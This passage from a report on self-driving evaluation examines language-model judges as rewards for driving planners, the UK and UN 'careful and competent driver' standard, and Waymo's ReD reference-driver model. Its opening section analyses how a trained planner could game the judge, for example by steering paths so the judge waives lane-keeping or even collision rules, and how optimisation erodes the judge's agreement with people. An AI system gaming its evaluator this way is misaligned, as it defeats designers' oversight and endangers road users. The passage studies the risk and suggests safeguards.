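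Both teams suggest using their judges to train planners, but neither has done it. DriveCritic would be awkward to use because it only picks the better of two plans. Comparing every pair among eight plans for one scene would take 28 runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, or 56 if the designer checked each pair in both orders. DriveJudge gives each plan a number, so it would fit existing training methods with little change.

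Although DriveJudge can ignore existing rules, it cannot add new ones. In the side-road merge, making room for the waiting driver reduces the car's progress. If DriveJudge treats progress as irrelevant there, making room and holding speed both get full marks, so the planner has no incentive to make room.

A planner might also learn to influence which rules the judge applies, because the judge bases that choice on images with the proposed path drawn on them. If the judge tends to waive lane keeping whenever a path curves around a parked car, the planner could gain by swinging out much further than necessary. Even the collision rule could be waived this way. Under the judge's instructions, collisions always matter, but the formula doesn't enforce this. A designer could prevent the worst cases by applying the collision rule to every plan, regardless of the judge's output.

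Training would probably also reduce the judge's agreement with people. Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans for a scene. The judge correctly gives 95 sensible plans a score of 0.9, but wrongly gives five bad ones a score of 1. Training makes those five more likely because they score highest, so the judge will be wrong about a growing share of the planner's proposals.

Real errors would be less regular, but Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect in TOAD. After one round of search, the actual score of the candidate path with the highest predicted PDM Score had risen by 0.008, but its rate of driving in the correct direction had fallen from 94% to 91%. The path that TOAD uses has to stay fairly close to the original plan, and its rate was still 93% after ten rounds.

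Keeping a planner close to its original behaviour, or to human driving, should therefore slow the decline in agreement but may not prevent it. Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying close to the recorded human path, and its score still halved under playback.

The published agreement rates of 76% and 83% are weak evidence of how well either judge would work as a reward, because every test pair included a recorded human trajectory. During training, the judge would have to compare plans that all came from the same model, many of them nearly alike. A designer checking whether the judge still agreed with people would need people to compare the trained planner's own plans, and to repeat this after further training changed the plans.

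## A model of the careful and competent driver as a yardstick

Whatever reward developers use, a regulator has to decide whether the trained car drives well enough for public roads. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The aim is for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. Ministers have to consider the statement when they authorise a vehicle and when they review the whole fleet each year.

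### The standard in late 2026

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains a draft of the statement. The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, not above it, and lists ten principles, including obeying traffic law, driving smoothly, behaving predictably and being considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* explained that the department still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament has to approve the final version. The government aims to have the whole Act in force in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

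On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, China and Canada, has no such arrangement. The United Nations (2026) has notified members of the 1958 agreement that they have six months to object. Officials expect the rules to take effect after that period, in January 2027.

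Neither text specifies what a careful and competent driver would do in a given situation. The Department for Transport had asked the public and the industry, but no clear definition emerged. People named behaviours such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking, much as the instructors and racing drivers did in Doubek and colleagues' interviews. Participants in six public workshops often found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

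The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided that small early fleets would produce too little data to test such a target, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help with authorisation. British officials have instead adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter examiner training. Both approaches rely on trained people to recognise the tacit part of the standard.

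Another approach is to build a computer model of a careful and competent driver and put it in the same situation as the car. In May 2026 the UK proposed a change to the guidance on the UN rules, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they apply the careful and competent driver standard, and could either assess the car's behaviour or compare the car with such a model, called a reference driver.

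### From reaction time to a complete response

Waymo has used models of a careful and competent driver for years. An earlier one, NIEON (Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict), estimates when an attentive driver would react to a threat. Its successor, ReD (Reference Driver), also predicts what the driver would do next and keeps adjusting as events unfold. Waymo (2026) describes ReD as a benchmark for how a careful, competent person avoids a collision. Researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology published the model in June 2026 in the *Nature Communications* paper *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026).

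Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, holds that living things act to keep observing what they expect and prefer, and so to avoid surprise. A driver expects to travel in their lane at a comfortable speed with nothing in the way. If an oncoming car crosses into that lane, a collision becomes likely, and the driver looks for a plan that leads back to the driving they expect and prefer.

The model scores each plan by its expected free energy, and prefers the plan with the lowest:

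expected free energy = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

The sum covers the next six seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. Epistemic value is what the driver would learn from the plan, for example by moving over to see past a parked van. Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match the driver's preferences. With the published settings, and leaving out steering effort and safety margins, it works out at each step as:

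pragmatic value = −2(v − v₀)² − 50a² − penalties

Here v is speed in m/s, v₀ is the speed the driver wants, and a is acceleration or braking in m/s². The penalty is 1,000 for being on a lane boundary or in the opposite lane, 10,000 for a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s, and 15,000 for leaving the road.

This objective is a weighted sum, like most of the driving rewards described earlier. Schumann and colleagues argue that it has a firmer theoretical basis than an ordinary reward. But when they removed epistemic value, the results barely changed, and they accept that in these tests the model could work with pragmatic value alone. They also set 13 of the model's parameters by hand. The yardstick therefore contains its own reward function, although its designers tuned the model to reproduce human behaviour and tested it on behaviour they had not used for tuning.

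### What happens before the brake

The modelled driver cannot see distances or speeds directly. It sees how large another vehicle looks and how fast that image grows, which researchers call looming:

growth of the image ≈ width × closing speed / distance²

The driver does not notice a car's visual angle growing at less than 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide, the closing speed has to reach about 0.8 m/s at a distance of 25 metres, 3 m/s at 50 metres and 12.5 m/s at 100 metres before the driver notices.

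The model then simulates 75 versions of what the other vehicle might do, with random changes in its speed and steering. A filter makes versions in which the vehicle follows the rules more likely. Without it, the modelled driver would be far too cautious, because any oncoming car could swerve. Once the other vehicle breaks a rule, the filter stops favouring compliant versions, and the dangerous ones get more weight. In the published version, the researchers had to choose and program the norms themselves, and they included only those that each test needed, such as staying in lane or giving way. Waymo's announcement nonetheless contrasts ReD with methods that rely on hand-coded rules.

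A threat does not change the driver's plan at once. At every step, the model calculates how far the current plan falls short of the best possible future and adds this to a running total:

new total = old total + λ × shortfall

When the total reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan. The published λ is about 0.0000011, so a steady shortfall of 150,000 triggers a new plan after 1.2 seconds and one of 300,000 after 0.6 seconds. The model then generates 100 candidate plans and uses the best ten to guide the next 100. It stops after ten rounds, so it can miss the best way out, as a person under pressure can.

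Drivers use one foot for both pedals, so the model also adds a 0.2-second delay when the driver switches between them. In one simulation, the modelled driver was travelling at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car braked hard.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the car ahead is braking | 0.6 s |
| Accumulating enough surprise to change plan | 0.6 s |
| Moving from the accelerator to the brake | 0.2 s |
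| Total | 1.4 s |

The preferences determine whether the model brakes or steers. Braking at 3 m/s² loses 450 points per step and braking at 6 m/s² loses 1,800, compared with 1,000 for crossing into the next lane. Being stopped also loses 200 points per step for a driver who wants to travel at 10 m/s and 1,250 for one who wants to travel at 25 m/s. So the model tends to brake at low speeds and to swerve at high speeds, often while braking.

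### Three kinds of conflict

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model on two kinds of conflict and kept a third kind for testing. In the first, the car ahead brakes suddenly. Over 896 simulations, the model took longer to brake when it had been following at a greater distance, and it braked harder when it had less time, as earlier studies had found in people. It collided only when it had been following half a second behind. The earlier studies contain too little detail to check how often people would brake and how often they would steer.

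In the other tuning conflict, an oncoming car drifts across the line. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, 21 or 22 people had faced each of three versions of this conflict. When the car crossed steeply, most people steered towards the opposite lane, and when it came only partly across, most steered towards the edge of the road. When it headed straight for them, most crashed. The model behaved much the same way, colliding in about 82% of the straight-on runs. Its typical reaction times were also close to the human ones, except that it steered at least half a second later than people did when the car came only partly across.

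The strongest evidence comes from the third conflict, because the researchers had not tuned the model on it. In a Canadian simulator study, people approached a junction on a green light and a car from the right turned into their lane. Both the people and the model usually avoided the car if it pulled out from a standstill, but often crashed if it arrived without stopping. Each version had 26 participants, and the median reaction times of the model and the people generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds. The samples are small and come from simulators with one other vehicle in each scene, but the match is good for a conflict not used in tuning.

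The researchers tested ADAPT, a model that learns from recordings, on the oncoming-car conflict. It reproduced human behaviour poorly, probably because ordinary recordings contain few emergencies.

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of their own model one at a time, and some of the reduced versions drove more safely. Without uncertainty about the other car's movements, the model avoided every collision with the oncoming car and at the junction. Without the expectation that others obey the rules, it avoided nearly every collision at the junction. They warn that some of this advantage is clear only in hindsight, since an early swerve would have been a mistake if the oncoming car had returned to its lane. This is a fair defence of hesitation as human behaviour, but it does not settle whether a careful driver would trust a car that is approaching a junction without slowing down.

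### Typical, ideal and wanted driving

To use the model as a yardstick, a tester runs the trained car's software and the model separately through the same simulated conflict and compares how often and how hard each collides. Both need many runs because the model's choices are partly random. No person has to rate the driving, so a developer can repeat the test in thousands of scenes. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, but did not publish the cars' results when it announced ReD.

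What such a result means depends on which of three questions it answers:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How do people drive? | Crash records, recordings and simulator studies |
| How would an idealised driver act? | A definition or model of someone attentive and skilled |
| How do people think a car should drive? | Ratings, surveys and public workshops |

The answers can differ widely when an oncoming car heads straight for the driver. Most people crash in that situation, but a driver with more time to think would crash less often, since the model's collision rate fell from 82% to 52% when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans. People might expect a computer to do even better, but nobody in these studies asked them. A car that crashed in 70% of such encounters would crash less often than ReD but might still appal the public.

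The researchers fitted the model to how people drive, while Waymo presents it as a careful and competent driver. It resembles one in that it is never drunk or distracted. About a tenth of the participants did not noticeably react before hitting the car that failed to stop at the junction, and the model leaves out such lapses. Otherwise its settings are meant to match typical participants, including their hesitation and limited planning, and a driver with those traits may not be careful and competent even when attentive.

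The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Those human drivers include impaired and distracted ones, and the department says that a careful and competent driver is better than average. A lower crash rate than the average human driver's therefore does not prove that a car meets the legal standard.

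Meeting the standard also does not prove that a car drives as people want. Workshop participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than average, and some respondents to the department's earlier call for evidence thought it was too low for a machine. The students in Basu and colleagues' study similarly preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did.

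### A yardstick from a company under test

Waymo has an interest in a benchmark that its cars can beat. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Waymo, which also paid Delft for part of the lead author's research. Waymo has pending patents that may cover some of the techniques. Two of the Waymo researchers also worked on the Leeds study that supplied the data on oncoming cars.

Small changes to the model's parameters can change the standard it sets, and the model is most sensitive to λ and the collision penalty. Halving λ would double the time that surprise takes to build up. In the braking example, that would add 0.6 seconds, during which the car travels another 9 metres, and the slower reference driver would be easier to beat. The data do not determine λ exactly, because small changes in either direction improved some measures of fit and worsened others. Changing the penalty for leaving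 the road made no significant difference, so the tests give little reason to prefer 15,000 to another figure.

Publication helps protect against a convenient choice of model. Independent reviewers examined the paper, and the journal published their reports. The settings, simulation results and code are also public, so anyone can check whether a later version reacts more slowly. The junction data came from researchers who did not work on the model. However, the reviewers assessed a model of human behaviour, so their approval does not show that this behaviour is the right standard for a car. The licence covers research, teaching and academic benchmarking but not commercial use, so a rival company could not simply use the code to test its own product.

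Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on how to use such models. A regulator that fixed the settings and chose the test scenes itself would remove much of the conflict of interest. Under the draft British principles, it would also have to check that the human data came from comparable places and adequately represented British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The Leeds study meets part of that requirement. The other data came from several countries, and the Canadian junction test involves a right turn on red, where European rules differ.

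### No reason to let anyone in

The published model covers only a few seconds of danger. It does not account for fog, glare or darkness, its looming threshold does not suit a pedestrian stepping out from the side, and Schumann and colleagues have not tested it in crowded scenes. Most importantly, it assumes that other road users will not react to the driver. That is acceptable when a car is already swerving across the road, but it means the model cannot represent negotiation, such as flashing the headlights or deliberately leaving a gap. The researchers list such reactions among the things to add, and Waymo says the approach could extend to everyday interactions.

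The model accounts for comfort only indirectly. It avoids hard braking and steering because they take effort, and does not separately represent what passengers feel. It does not account for courtesy at all. In the side-road merge, the modelled driver loses 8 points per step for slowing by 2 m/s to make room, and the waiting driver's delay is not counted. The modelled driver would make room only if its own safety required it, and a car could match ReD in every collision test without ever letting another driver in.

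The draft British principles include a duty to be considerate, at least towards pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, report that their law firm found the wording "be considerate around" too weak and asked for something stronger. An examiner who watches a car in ordinary traffic can check whether it is considerate, which no collision test can do.
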